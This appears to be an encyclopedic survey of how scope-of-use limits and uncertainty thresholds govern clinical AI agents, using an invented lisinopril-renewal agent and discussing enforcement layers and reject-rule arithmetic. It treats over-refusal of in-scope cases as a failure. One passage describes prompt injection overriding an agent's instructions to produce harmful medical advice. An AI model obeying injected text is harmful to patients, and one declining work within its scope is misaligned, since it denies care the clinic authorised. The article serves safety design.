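# Scope-of-use limits and uncertainty thresholds for AI agents in clinical decision support

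## Clinical decision-support agents and the two kinds of limit

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives patient-specific information or recommendations to inform a decision about care. Early systems applied rules written by experts, such as one that shows a warning when a doctor orders an antibiotic that interacts with a patient's warfarin. Later systems learned from data and returned a prediction, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis. Large language models that can call other software have since made agents possible. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as a record search or an order form. It can look up blood results, ask the patient a question, compare the answer with a guideline and prepare a prescription, and some agents can also send the prescription.

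When software only displays recommendations, a wrong one does harm only if someone acts on it. But an agent's error can reach the patient before any clinician sees it, so someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do unsupervised. Two kinds of limit are used for this. A scope-of-use limit states the patients, conditions, users, settings, data and actions for which a clinic may use an agent. An uncertainty threshold is the level of estimated error risk above which the agent must not decide or act alone. Doctors, regulators and researchers disagree about how far to rely on either limit, and about whether to rely more on a clinician's approval or on a record of tested performance.

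### From a risk score to an agent

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, distinguish agents from older software by the number of steps they take. A chest X-ray model takes an image, returns a probable diagnosis and stops. An agent told to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment retrieves the guidelines, assesses the risk of bleeding, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring plan, and each result can change what it does next. An ordinary chatbot falls between the two. It can hold a long conversation about blood thinners, but it works from what the user types and changes nothing outside the conversation.

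A hypothetical agent that renews prescriptions for lisinopril, a common medicine for high blood pressure, illustrates the loop. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium, sometimes enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. It can also worsen kidney function in some patients and harm a fetus. Before each renewal, the agent therefore checks blood pressure, kidney function, potassium and pregnancy status. It can then renew the prescription unchanged, ask for missing information, or defer. Deferral is a form of abstention (declining to give an answer or take an action) in which the agent passes the decision to a clinician. A danger sign overrides all three choices. If the patient mentions a swollen tongue, which can be a severe reaction to lisinopril, the agent must direct her to urgent care at once, which is called emergency escalation.

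Suppose a woman of 44 requests a lisinopril renewal through her clinic's app. The agent reads her record and finds a blood pressure of 128/78 from last month, normal kidney function and potassium from five months ago, and no entry about pregnancy for two years. It asks whether she is or could be pregnant, and she answers no. It plans to confirm the dose, look for new medicines that interact with lisinopril, and draft the renewal. It then uses a tool to search pharmacy records and finds a potassium supplement that another clinic prescribed three weeks ago. The agent checks its plan against this finding and sees that it can no longer rely on the normal potassium test, which predates the supplement. The last step is to recommend or act, and here the agent should ask for a new blood test or defer.

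A risk score would have used the five-month-old potassium value and returned a low number. A chatbot could have explained the interaction if the patient had thought to mention the supplement.

The same loop also adds ways to fail. Dinc and Ardic point out that agents often fail in the workflow, by stopping too early, choosing the wrong tool or leaving an ambiguity unreported, even when every individual prediction is correct. An agent that reaches the correct diagnosis but omits the confirmatory test has failed at its task. Their article is a viewpoint based on illustrative scenarios, not a trial, so it doesn't measure how often such failures occur.

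### Five levels of autonomy

The harm a wrong step can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do with its conclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. According to the law firm Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper covers everything from a health risk score to software that prescribes medication by itself. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026), a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, divides that range into five levels. For lisinopril, the levels are roughly as follows.

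- A0, informational support: the software displays the patient's last potassium result beside the renewal request.
- A1, advisory decision support: the software recommends renewal, and the doctor writes the prescription herself.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: the agent fills in the prescription, which goes to the pharmacy only after a doctor has approved it for that patient.
- A3, bounded delegated action: the agent sends the renewal itself whenever the patient meets conditions that the clinic set in advance.
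- A4, adaptive autonomous management: the agent looks after the patient's blood pressure for months, changing the dose or the medicine as readings come in.

Liu and Liu stress two boundaries in this scale. The action-enablement boundary runs between A1 and A2, where software begins to prepare orders that are ready to execute. From there on, they require a clinician's explicit, informed authorisation of the particular case before release. A doctor can confirm a prepared prescription with a click, without having to think about the dose as they would when writing it, and this makes automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) more likely. The delegation boundary runs between A2 and A3, where the agent starts to execute orders that nobody has authorised case by case at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise treats drafting an order set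 (a bundle of tests and treatments) for approval and placing it as different levels of agency. It adds that human oversight matters most when it comes before an irreversible or high-consequence action.

Each level applies to a specific task and action within a given workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an online guide for hospital leaders, mentions tools that draft replies to patients' messages and in some configurations also send them, so changing one setting moves such a tool across the delegation boundary.

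UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, seems to belong at A3. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, which records a clearance based on likeness to a device already on the market, describes how it works. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment algorithm and the blood glucose targets. The app computes the patient's dosing instructions from those settings, and the summary describes no step at which a clinician approves each instruction. The placing is arguable, because a plan written for one patient could already count as case-specific authorisation. According to the law firm Steptoe, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, and the language model only conducts the conversation. Automated glycaemic controllers are a clearer example of A3. The FDA describes them as software that adjusts insulin delivery automatically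 through a connected pump and glucose monitor, so there is no person between the calculation and the dose.

Other schemes divide the range differently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* first allows a system to act at level 3, where the dentist authorises the objective and can interrupt while, for example, a robot guides an implant along an approved path. This level shares features with both A2 and A3. There are few examples of A4. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses a three-level scale whose top level is an agent that runs a whole clinical workflow with minimal oversight, and in July 2026 it found no system that fully reached that level.

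According to Liu and Liu, an agent need not move up the scale, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level permanently. They also state that classifying a system does not establish that it is reliable.

### Why one limit cannot replace the other

A level of autonomy does not specify which patients the agent may handle at that level. Dinc and Ardic define an agent's scope by the conditions and populations it covers, its authority to act, and the risk of the decision. In their example, an agent that monitors patients after surgery may fetch laboratory results and assess trends, but must consult a clinician before changing a dose or ordering a scan. Liu and Liu propose recording such permissions in an "automation scope of practice."

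Suppose the clinic limits the lisinopril agent to adults who take lisinopril for high blood pressure and nothing else, have been on the same dose for a year, are not pregnant, and have potassium and kidney results less than twelve months old. The agent may prescribe only a renewal of the same dose for up to 90 days. Any other case goes to a clinician. The clinic also sets an uncertainty threshold of 5%, so the agent renews alone only if it estimates the risk of a wrong decision at 5% or less. The agent and all these figures are invented.

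A clinic's scope of use falls within a wider legal one. The intended use of a medical device is the purpose its maker declares for it, and regulators judge the device against that purpose. In the United States, intended use also helps determine whether software counts as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support functions from the definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four criteria for that exemption, one of which rules out software intended to analyse medical images. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, notes that the limits of intended use are difficult to confirm for a generative model that can take on diverse and new tasks.

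Now suppose a man takes lisinopril for heart failure. His four readings are normal, and the agent estimates a 1% risk that renewal would be wrong. The case passes the uncertainty threshold but falls outside the scope-of-use limit, because heart failure is not on the list. A boundary violation is an answer or action the agent gives although its limits forbid it, so renewing the prescription would be one even if every cardiologist agreed with it. Dinc and Ardic similarly argue that an agent that orders a scan outside its authority has broken its constraints, whether or not the patient needed the scan.

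The woman with the potassium supplement is the reverse case. She meets every condition in the clinic's scope, including the one about recent results, because nobody thought to write a rule about supplements. Only a high estimate of error risk can stop the renewal. Tightening the threshold would catch more patients like her, but it would also increase over-refusal, where the agent declines in-scope cases it could have handled safely.

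The two limits together are meant to prevent six failures.

| Failure | In the lisinopril example | Limit that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| An out-of-scope case accepted | The agent renews for the man with heart failure | Scope-of-use limit, through its list of patients and conditions |
| False confidence | It estimates a 2% risk of error in a group of cases where it is wrong 10% of the time | Uncertainty threshold, if someone has checked the estimates against outcomes |
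| Action on missing data | It renews although the last potassium result is three years old | Scope-of-use limit, through its list of required data; the threshold for gaps that no rule names |
| A missed emergency | It renews for a patient who mentions a swollen tongue | Scope-of-use limit, through a list of danger signs that trigger emergency escalation; the threshold for vague symptoms |
| An unauthorised action | It doubles the dose | Scope-of-use limit, through its list of permitted actions |
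| Gradual drift beyond the approved task | It begins with renewals, goes on to comment on home readings and ends up advising on doses | Scope-of-use limit, with a fresh authorisation at set points |

The scope-of-use limit appears in five of the six rows, which may make it look more effective than it is. A list excludes only what its writers foresaw, and putting it in a policy document does not enforce it. The clinic needs an enforcement layer, meaning software outside the model that can block, change or redirect what the model proposes. For the fifth row, an order form that accepts only the current dose would be enough.

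False confidence also defeats the uncertainty threshold that should catch it, because risky cases pass under the threshold when the uncertainty estimates are too low. Readers cannot easily spot these cases either, since generative models can produce false statements that look authentic to the user, as the FDA warned in the same briefing.

Drift in an agent's task is hard to catch because each step looks like a small extension of the last. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* argues that the initial authorisation may also become insufficient as the patient's condition changes and earlier actions take effect. It proposes a boundary at which the agent's permissions automatically shrink or lapse until a person has reassessed the case, whereas an alert alone would leave them unchanged.

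### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

A clinic that sets a threshold wants to know how the threshold affects a whole caseload. Suppose 100 patients, all within scope, ask for a renewal. The agent proposes a decision for each, with a confidence level, and a panel of doctors later marks every proposal right or wrong.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong | Coverage if the agent decides this row and those above | Selective risk at that coverage |
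|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 49 | 1 | 50% | 1 in 50 (2%) |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 80% | 4 in 80 (5%) |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 | 100% | 10 in 100 (10%) |

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. This agent is calibrated, since nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right, and confidence matches accuracy in the other two rows as well. Coverage is the share of cases the agent decides itself rather than defers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

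With the threshold at 5% estimated risk, the agent decides only the fifty cases in the top row and gets one wrong. If the clinic raises the threshold to 10%, the agent decides thirty more cases and makes three more errors. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on factors not shown in the table, above all what happens to the cases that clinicians would otherwise have had to review.

Poor calibration can raise selective risk without changing coverage. If only 45 of the top 50 proposals were right, the agent would still decide half the caseload at a stated confidence of 98%, but its selective risk would be 10%. The agent also has to distinguish safer cases from riskier ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. An agent that assigned 90% confidence to all 100 cases and was right in 90 of them would be perfectly calibrated, yet a threshold of 5% would defer every case and a threshold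 of 10% would defer none.

Selective risk also gives all errors equal weight, so a mistaken renewal in early pregnancy counts the same as one a few weeks ahead of an overdue blood-pressure check. All 100 patients were within scope, so none of these figures applies to the man with heart failure.

### Four positions on where the weight should fall

Supporters of a fixed scope would settle in advance which patients and actions an agent may handle and have software block the rest, much as UpDoc's design prevents the language model from setting the dose. Supporters of measured uncertainty would let the agent decide cases in which its estimated risk of error is low and defer the others. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) defend a similar division of labour in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*. A third camp wants a clinician to approve every consequential decision,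 and can cite the American Medical Association (AMA) policy that AI must not replace physicians' decision-making, reported in TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. Supporters of tested competence would widen an agent's authority as evidence of its performance accumulates. The AMA also adopted this principle in an October framework, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The principle somewhat resembles competency-based evaluation, which the FDA has put up for discussion, according to the law firm WSGR's *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

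## The case for fixing an agent's scope in advance

A main argument for a fixed scope is that people can inspect a written limit before the agent is used with patients. The lisinopril clinic's rule, for example, is that potassium and kidney results must be less than twelve months old. A pharmacist can argue that twelve months is too long. A tester can give the software results 364, 365 and 366 days old and see which it accepts, and the answer will be the same on every run. Nobody can test an instruction such as "renew only when it is safe" in that way, because its effect depends on how a language model interprets it in the context of the whole conversation.

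A fixed rule also does not depend on the model's confidence estimate, so an overconfident model cannot bypass it as it can an uncertainty threshold. If the rule requires a blood test and the result is missing, the agent stops whether the model's confidence is 60% or 99%.

A written limit makes the fault easier to find when something goes wrong. Either the rule was bad or the software failed to apply it, and the clinic can fix whichever it was.

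Supporters of other views accept some of this. Jia and colleagues would let an AI system decide certain cases alone, but they also set criteria for delegation in advance, and they apply them to a tool for histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. The dispute is about how much such criteria can contribute to safety.

### What a specification contains

Kallur reports that the American Medical Association, in its October framework, asks clinicians to identify an AI system's task, intended use, patient population and clinical setting, and to define its permitted scope of action. To apply such a limit, software needs further details, including which data must be present and when the permission expires. The clinic might write the specification below for the lisinopril agent. It expands on the rules given earlier, and its figures are also invented.

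| Part | Limit for the lisinopril agent |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults registered with the clinic who have taken the same dose for at least a year |
| Condition | High blood pressure, as the only recorded reason for the prescription |
| User | The patient, logged in to the clinic's app |
| Setting | Routine renewal requests from home, at least 30 days after any hospital stay |
| Required data | Potassium and kidney results from the past twelve months, a blood pressure reading from the past six, a current medicines list, and an answer given today about pregnancy where it could apply |
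| Permitted actions | Renew the same dose for up to 90 days, ask listed questions, request a standard blood test, defer to a clinician, direct the patient to urgent care |
| Exclusions | Pregnancy, a past swelling reaction to lisinopril or a related drug, results outside the clinic's range, any medicine on the clinic's interaction list, and requests for any other drug |
| Expiry | Six months after signature, or at once if the model, the guideline or the order form changes |

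An empty field has to count as a failure. If the record gives no reason for the prescription, the agent must not infer one from the patient's age and blood pressure. *Digital Nutrition Care Ecosystem* proposes treating gaps the same way in dietary advice. Each task has a list of required information. Advice on restricting potassium, for example, requires recent laboratory values, kidney function and current medicines. If an item is missing, the agent should ask a question or abstain.

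Four requests show how the specification works. In the first, a 58-year-old man asks for his usual 10 mg dose. He has taken it for six years, his test results from four months ago were normal, and no exclusion applies. The agent renews the prescription for 90 days without involving a clinician.

A 31-year-old woman requests the same medicine and says, when asked, that she is eight weeks pregnant. The exclusion blocks the renewal, but she may have three weeks of tablets left at home and keep taking them. Each exclusion therefore needs to specify what happens next as well as block the request. In this case, a clinician should call her the same day.

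The third patient's last kidney test is 19 months old. The agent can request a new test but cannot renew his prescription. It also defers the case, because someone has to decide whether to give him a short supply while he waits, and that decision is not on the list of permitted actions.

The fourth patient qualifies for a lisinopril renewal and asks in the same message for zolpidem, a sleeping tablet. The agent renews the lisinopril but passes the zolpidem request to a clinician, because zolpidem is not on its list of permitted drugs. Such a list is an easy limit to write, and Utah's pilot of automated renewals also uses one.

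The agent did not have to estimate a probability in any of these cases. But three of the four patients still needed a clinician, so a clinic with many such patients would save less work than it hoped.

### Enforcing the limit outside the model

An enforcement layer for this agent could work in five steps.

1. **Eligibility check.** Before the language model handles the request, ordinary code looks up the patient's age, diagnosis, dose history and test dates. If any of them fails, the request goes to a clinician, and the model gets no access to the order form.
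2. **Restricted tools.** The model can call only the tools that the clinic has granted: a record search, a set of questions, a blood test request, a referral to a clinician and a lisinopril renewal form. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends this kind of whitelisting together with explicit permissions for each action. There is no tool that orders zolpidem, so a patient who talks the model into agreeing still gets no prescription for it.
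3. **Dose and contraindication rules.** These are deterministic, which means that the same input always produces the same result. When the model submits the form, code compares the dose with the last prescription and checks the medicines list and test results again. A form for 20 mg fails if the patient takes 10 mg, whatever explanation the model attaches.
4. **Output check.** A model can also do harm in words. "Take two tablets until Friday" doubles the dose without any order form, so software has to check messages before the patient sees them. The clinic can make this check strict by allowing only approved wording with gaps for dates and doses. If the agent writes freely, the check needs a keyword filter or a second model, and much of the certainty of a fixed rule disappears.
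5. **Log.** The system stores the request, the data it used, each rule that fired and the outcome. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* would also record the version of each rule, and would use access controls to prevent the agent from changing its own permissions or the evidence against which the software checks them.

The agent has to check for danger signs before it checks eligibility. Otherwise, it could turn away an ineligible patient without noticing a danger sign such as a swollen tongue.

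A clinic that wants limits independent of the model's judgement also has to collect the decisive facts without relying on that judgement. Suppose the clinic lets patients answer the pregnancy question in their own words, and one writes "we've been trying and I'm a bit late." If the model records this as "no", every later rule runs correctly on a false input and the renewal goes out. Buttons marked "yes", "no" and "not sure" would avoid the problem, though the exchange would feel less like a conversation.

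Pasting the specification into the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each conversation, would make forbidden answers less likely but not impossible, because the model receives the clinic's rules and the patient's message in the same stream of text. This approach takes only an afternoon, saves the clinic most of this work, and can express nuances that are hard to code. But it is open to prompt injection, where text in a message or a retrieved document overrides the original instructions. Zheng, Chua and colleagues report in *From Guardrails to Compilers* that prompt injection produced harmful medical advice in 94.4% of attempts in one 2025 study. A supplier's update can also change how the model follows a prompt, even if the clinic hasn't edited it.

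Also stating the scope in the prompt is worthwhile because it lets the agent explain a refusal sensibly and avoid proposing renewals that the next step will block.

### Compiling the rules into the agent's plan

Zheng, a data-management researcher in Singapore, and five hospital doctors there take the idea of external enforcement furthest. In a 2026 database workshop paper, they argue that hallucinated doses and omitted steps of care are failures of the runtime, the software that runs the model. A database rejects an entry that breaks a declared rule, no matter who submits it. The platforms that run clinical agents have no equivalent, so developers add filters that inspect the text after the model has written it.

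One proposal is a constraint-first runtime, which converts each request into a plan of small steps with checks between them and uses the language model for only some of the steps. In the proposal's example, a tumour board (a meeting of specialists who review cancer cases) asks an agent about drug options for a patient whose colorectal cancer has spread and carries an activating KRAS mutation. A model might suggest cetuximab, which this mutation rules out. In the proposed runtime, one step fetches the mutation and the patient's medicines, and another has the model draft possible treatments. A check then finds the forbidden combination of mutation and drug class, and the system issues and logs a warning instead of recommending the drug.

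The design has four layers:

- The specification layer holds the coded guideline rules, with their version numbers, and the data that each of the agent's capabilities may access.
- The planner arranges the steps and checks. It also chooses what happens when a check fails: refuse, warn and log, or ask a clinician to confirm. It can never skip a contraindication check to save time.
- The execution layer runs the plan, examines what each tool returns and interrupts the run when a step breaks a constraint.
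- The audit layer stores the evidence, the rules in force and any clinician's override, so that an auditor can replay the decision.

Zheng and colleagues sort the constraints into six classes: guideline contraindications, correct medical coding, traceable evidence, facts about the particular patient, data-access policies, and uncertainty. The ban on renewing lisinopril in pregnancy is a guideline contraindication, while the check on this patient's kidney function falls under facts about the particular patient.

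The sixth class addresses a concern doctors are likely to have about hard-coded medicine. Cancer specialists sometimes have good reason to depart from a guideline, for example when a patient has exhausted the standard treatments. The runtime therefore separates hard constraints from soft norms. A clinician may override a soft norm if she records a reason and signs it. The system records a failure if the agent breaks a hard constraint or if someone overrides a norm without a signed reason.

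Nobody has tested the runtime as a whole. Zheng and colleagues call their work a vision paper and claim no implemented system. They suggest first building a minimal version, with one class of constraint and one signed record, and measuring its overhead and what it catches on real hospital work. Researchers have built and tested many of the components outside medicine, but combining them is the difficult part.

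The closest clinical evidence cited is a 2024 randomised trial in intensive care, where tailoring drug-interaction alerts to that setting reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations. Doctors override about 90% of untailored alerts. The trial supports adapting rules to the setting in which they will run, but it did not test rules that block an agent, because the alerts went to doctors, who were free to ignore them. The promise of safety "by construction" also covers only the constraints that someone has written correctly.

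### Withholding, downgrading and suspending

A scope fixed in advance can include rules for narrowing it. Liu and Liu propose an automation scope of practice that records an agent's permissions and the operating conditions on which they depend. The term echoes the scope of practice for nurses or pharmacists, which lists the tasks they may perform under their licences.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) advises hospitals to divide a workflow into tasks and assign each to one of four tiers. Tier 0 is for decisions a physician must make, such as a final diagnosis or a chemotherapy dose. In tier 1, the AI drafts notes or summarises results. In tier 2, it may flag a drug interaction or a dose that looks wrong for the patient's kidney function, but a clinician must accept the output before anyone acts on it. In tier 3, it may carry out predefined steps,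 such as scheduling follow-up visits, within the institution's rules.

The hospital then asks how severe and reversible an error would be, how uncertain the output is, and whether bias could distort it. The hospital can move the task to a stricter tier based on the answers, or because the data are incomplete, the patient is unstable, or the use falls outside the context in which it validated the system.

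Pan and colleagues do not include prescription renewal among their examples. They put treatment selection in tier 0, and reminders, scheduling and low-risk triage support in tier 3. A clinic that let an agent renew lisinopril unaided would go further than any of their examples, although Pan and colleagues offer the tiers for local adaptation.

Liu and Liu say that when a supporting condition fails, the system can withhold, downgrade or suspend an action. In the lisinopril clinic, if a patient's kidney result is missing, the system might withhold his renewal and carry on with everyone else's. If the connection to the pharmacies' records fails, the medicines lists may be out of date, so the system might downgrade the agent from level A3 to A2, where it prepares renewals for a clinician to approve. If the laboratory changes the units in which it reports kidney function, and the clinic finds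 that the rules have been applied to the new numbers without conversion, the clinic might suspend all renewals until someone has corrected the rules and reviewed the affected patients.

Their companion paper on recoverability describes a mechanism for this. An execution gate outside the agent checks each consequential tool call against current permissions. The paper defines four states: delegated execution, restricted execution, recommendation only, and human control. A serious trigger can end autonomous execution immediately, skipping the intermediate states. The agent keeps monitoring the patient and tracking unfinished tasks where it has separate permission to do so, because suddenly losing those functions could itself cause harm.

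Once an agent's permissions have shrunk, only a person can restore them, and only for a defined scope and period; an improved reading is not enough. This asymmetry is sensible because restoring permissions by mistake lets the agent act on a patient whom nobody has reassessed, while a mistaken suspension usually causes some delay. But all three papers are conceptual, and none reports a trial of these controls. The companion paper warns that the controls could escalate too many cases or get clinicians into the habit of approving whatever appears.

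### Two devices with narrow scopes

Regulators have authorised medical software on terms close to these. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs taken at a primary care clinic. The authorisation covered only adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only photographs from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. The FDA advised against using the device in pregnancy, when the disease can progress quickly. The software checked image quality before looking for disease. If the images were unreadable, the operator retook them, and a patient whose eyes could not be photographed well enough went to an eye specialist.

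Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) ran the main trial supporting IDx-DR's authorisation, with 900 participants at ten primary care sites. The device detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. It produced a result for 96.1% of patients. These figures are meaningful because the device's narrow scope limits it to the same kind of patient, clinic and camera as in the trial. Even within this scope, it missed about one in eight of the patients it was meant to find.

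UpDoc, an insulin app, applies a fixed scope to treatment. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281). According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company says the app was the first cleared device to use patient-facing large language models. In its own documents, the FDA mentions only a "conversation service" and a separate "clinical service".

The design tightly limits the fixed algorithm that sets the dose, according to the 510(k) summary that the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter. A clinician chooses among 14 insulin products, and a dose can change by at most 20% at a time unless she sets another limit. The app can raise the dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but can lower it daily. Repeated reductions trigger a clinician review. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours, which is a good reason to make increases slower than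 reductions.

The app handles symptoms even more strictly. If a patient reports a symptom listed in her protocol, the app follows the protocol. For any other symptom, it locks and tells her to seek medical attention.

UpDoc may add insulins, languages and new ways of entering data under a change plan that the FDA approved in advance. According to the FDA's decision summary, every change must preserve the deterministic dosing logic, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. The matching requirement addresses the weak point in the lisinopril example, where the rules are correct but can be applied to a false fact from a conversation.

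The clearance is weaker evidence about patients' health, because UpDoc did no clinical testing. It tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use it without dangerous mistakes. The FDA cleared the software as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator.

IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM as a medical device* traces the product to the one relevant trial, a randomised study at Stanford that UpDoc's founders led before they started the company. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) gave half of 32 adults with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin according to a clinician's protocol. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 who used it had reached their blood glucose target, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care. The difference is large, but the trial was small and tested a predecessor, so it provides little evidence about rare dosing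 errors in the cleared app.

### Circumstances that no rule mentions

Opponents of a fixed scope reply that no list can include everything that matters about a patient. The woman with the potassium supplement in the previous section passed every rule because nobody had thought of supplements. Zheng and colleagues themselves acknowledge that guidelines contain ambiguities, exceptions and passages that call for judgement, and that coding them as rigid rules can give a false sense of precision.

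UpDoc's symptom lock suggests one answer, which is to list what is acceptable and defer everything else. The clinic then does not have to list every danger. The lisinopril agent's specification currently excludes medicines on an interaction list. If the clinic replaced this with a list of medicines that patients may safely take alongside lisinopril, the potassium supplement would not be on it, so the case would go to a clinician even though nobody foresaw it.

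Fixing the scope in advance leads to over-refusal. A patient who takes an unlisted hay-fever tablet now has to wait for a clinician too, at least until the clinic adds the tablet to the list. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by a regulatory consultancy, the FDA counts over-refusal as a failure in the tests its August discussion paper proposes for whether a device stays within its scope. A list of permitted medicines can also be checked only against what somebody has recorded. Some salt substitutes contain potassium chloride, and one bought at a supermarket won't appear in any pharmacy record. The clinic can add a question about salt substitutes, but only if someone thinks of them.

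Zheng and colleagues propose handling ambiguous guidelines by having the runtime encode only the nearly deterministic parts and leaving the rest to soft norms and clinicians. They would also test each set of rules on past patients' records and count how often it wrongly refuses or permits a case. This would expose many omissions before the agent treats anyone, but not the salt substitute, which is missing from the old records as well.

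A harder version of the objection is that actions can each be permissible but dangerous in sequence. In the recoverability paper's example, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin is travelling when a blood test falls due. Under an approved protocol, the agent postpones the test, continues the same dose, tells the patient that the last result was in range and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task may delete the only reminder about the test, and the patient could go on taking warfarin unmonitored.

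The paper's remedy is a ledger of obligations kept outside the agent. The postponed test stays on the ledger, with a deadline and a named owner, until someone reviews the result or an authorised person cancels the test and records why. This extends fixed rules from single actions to sequences and would flag the forgotten test, but it still depends on someone having recognised that postponing a test creates an obligation.

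Supporters of a fixed scope can concede that gaps will remain and still prefer this kind of failure. Once the clinic discovers the salt substitute, it can add and test one question, and the agent will ask every later patient. A language model that missed the same fact might or might not catch it next time, and nobody could be sure that a new instruction had fixed the problem. A fixed scope can also include an uncertainty threshold, as long as the threshold can only block renewals and never approve one that the rules forbid.

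## The case for letting uncertainty decide when an agent acts

Every approved scope includes some patients the agent will get wrong. The retinopathy device IDx-DR missed about one in eight of the patients it was meant to find. The lisinopril clinic's specification lets the agent renew prescriptions both for the woman with the potassium supplement and for a man with ten years of stable results and an unchanged medicines list, although renewing hers is much riskier. Supporters of measured uncertainty would therefore make the agent's permission to act depend on the risk in each case.

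*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to prescribing. When an agent prescribes by itself, no clinician takes part in the initial decision. If a case passes every fixed rule, only the model's confidence estimate determines whether to involve one. LaRocco and colleagues call the estimate the sole mechanism for deciding this, which is a slight overstatement because a fixed rule can also send a case to a clinician.

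In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, University of Maryland researchers Goodman and Morgan (2026) compare the doctor who oversees such a system to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. They worry about this arrangement because AI is much worse at signaling uncertainty than at passing medical exams. Supporters of measured uncertainty argue that if safety already depends on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty, developers should measure that estimate, correct it and tie the agent's permissions to it.

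### The reject rule

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the optimum rule for rejecting a character instead of guessing it.

Let L be the loss from a wrong action, d the loss from a deferral, and p the probability that the proposed action is wrong. A correct action causes no loss. The expected loss from acting is then p × L, while the loss from deferring is d whatever the right answer was. The agent should act only when p × L < d, or p < d/L.

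Suppose the lisinopril clinic judges a wrong renewal to be 50 times as bad as a deferral, which takes a few minutes of a clinician's time and makes the patient wait. With L = 50 and d = 1, the threshold is 2%. At a 1% risk of error, the expected loss from acting is 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1 from deferring, so the agent should act. At a 6% risk, the expected loss is 3, so the agent should defer. By the same arithmetic, the clinic's original threshold of 5% implied that a wrong renewal was only 20 times as bad as a deferral. Doctors and patients can argue about whether 20 or 50 is right more easily than about a bare percentage.

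A single value of L is too crude for a real clinic because some wrong renewals do far more harm than others. The clinic can instead assign a loss to each possible error, multiply it by the probability of that error, and add the results. The agent would then defer when there is a 1% chance of an error with a loss of 300, which gives 3, but act when there is a 4% chance of an error with a loss of 10, which gives 0.4.

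Some clinics will not want to express a doctor's minutes and a patient's injury in the same unit. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) analyse two alternatives. A user can set the highest selective risk it will tolerate and maximise coverage, or set the coverage and minimise selective risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, though with a different cut-off. The agent acts when the risk in the case is below the cut-off and abstains when it is above.

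A clinic that caps selective risk at 5% could still let the agent decide cases with a 10% risk of error, because safer cases bring the average down. In the earlier table of 100 renewals, the fifty proposals at 98% confidence and the thirty at 90% contain four errors in eighty, a selective risk of 5%, so the agent would decide all of them. A 5% limit on the risk of each case would send the thirty patients at 90% to a clinician.

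The rule also assumes that p is accurate. An agent that reports 98% confidence in each of 100 renewals is exactly at the break-even point. If the figure is accurate, two renewals are wrong and the loss is 2 × 50 = 100, the same as for deferring all of them. If the agent is right only 90% of the time, ten are wrong and the loss is 500, five times what the clinic would have lost with the agent switched off. Applying the rule would not reveal the error, because it uses only the reported figure.

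*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows more generally that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For example, the lisinopril agent might need 99% confidence to renew but only 90% to request a blood test. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), gives the same warning about any confidence score estimated from data, which in practice includes every score developers can get from a language model.

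*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule is less demanding than it looks, because it requires only knowing which side of the threshold a probability falls on. If the threshold is 2%, an agent that cannot distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk still makes the right decision, but one that mistakes a 5% risk for a 1% risk makes the wrong one.

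### Deciding on a treatment and deciding who decides

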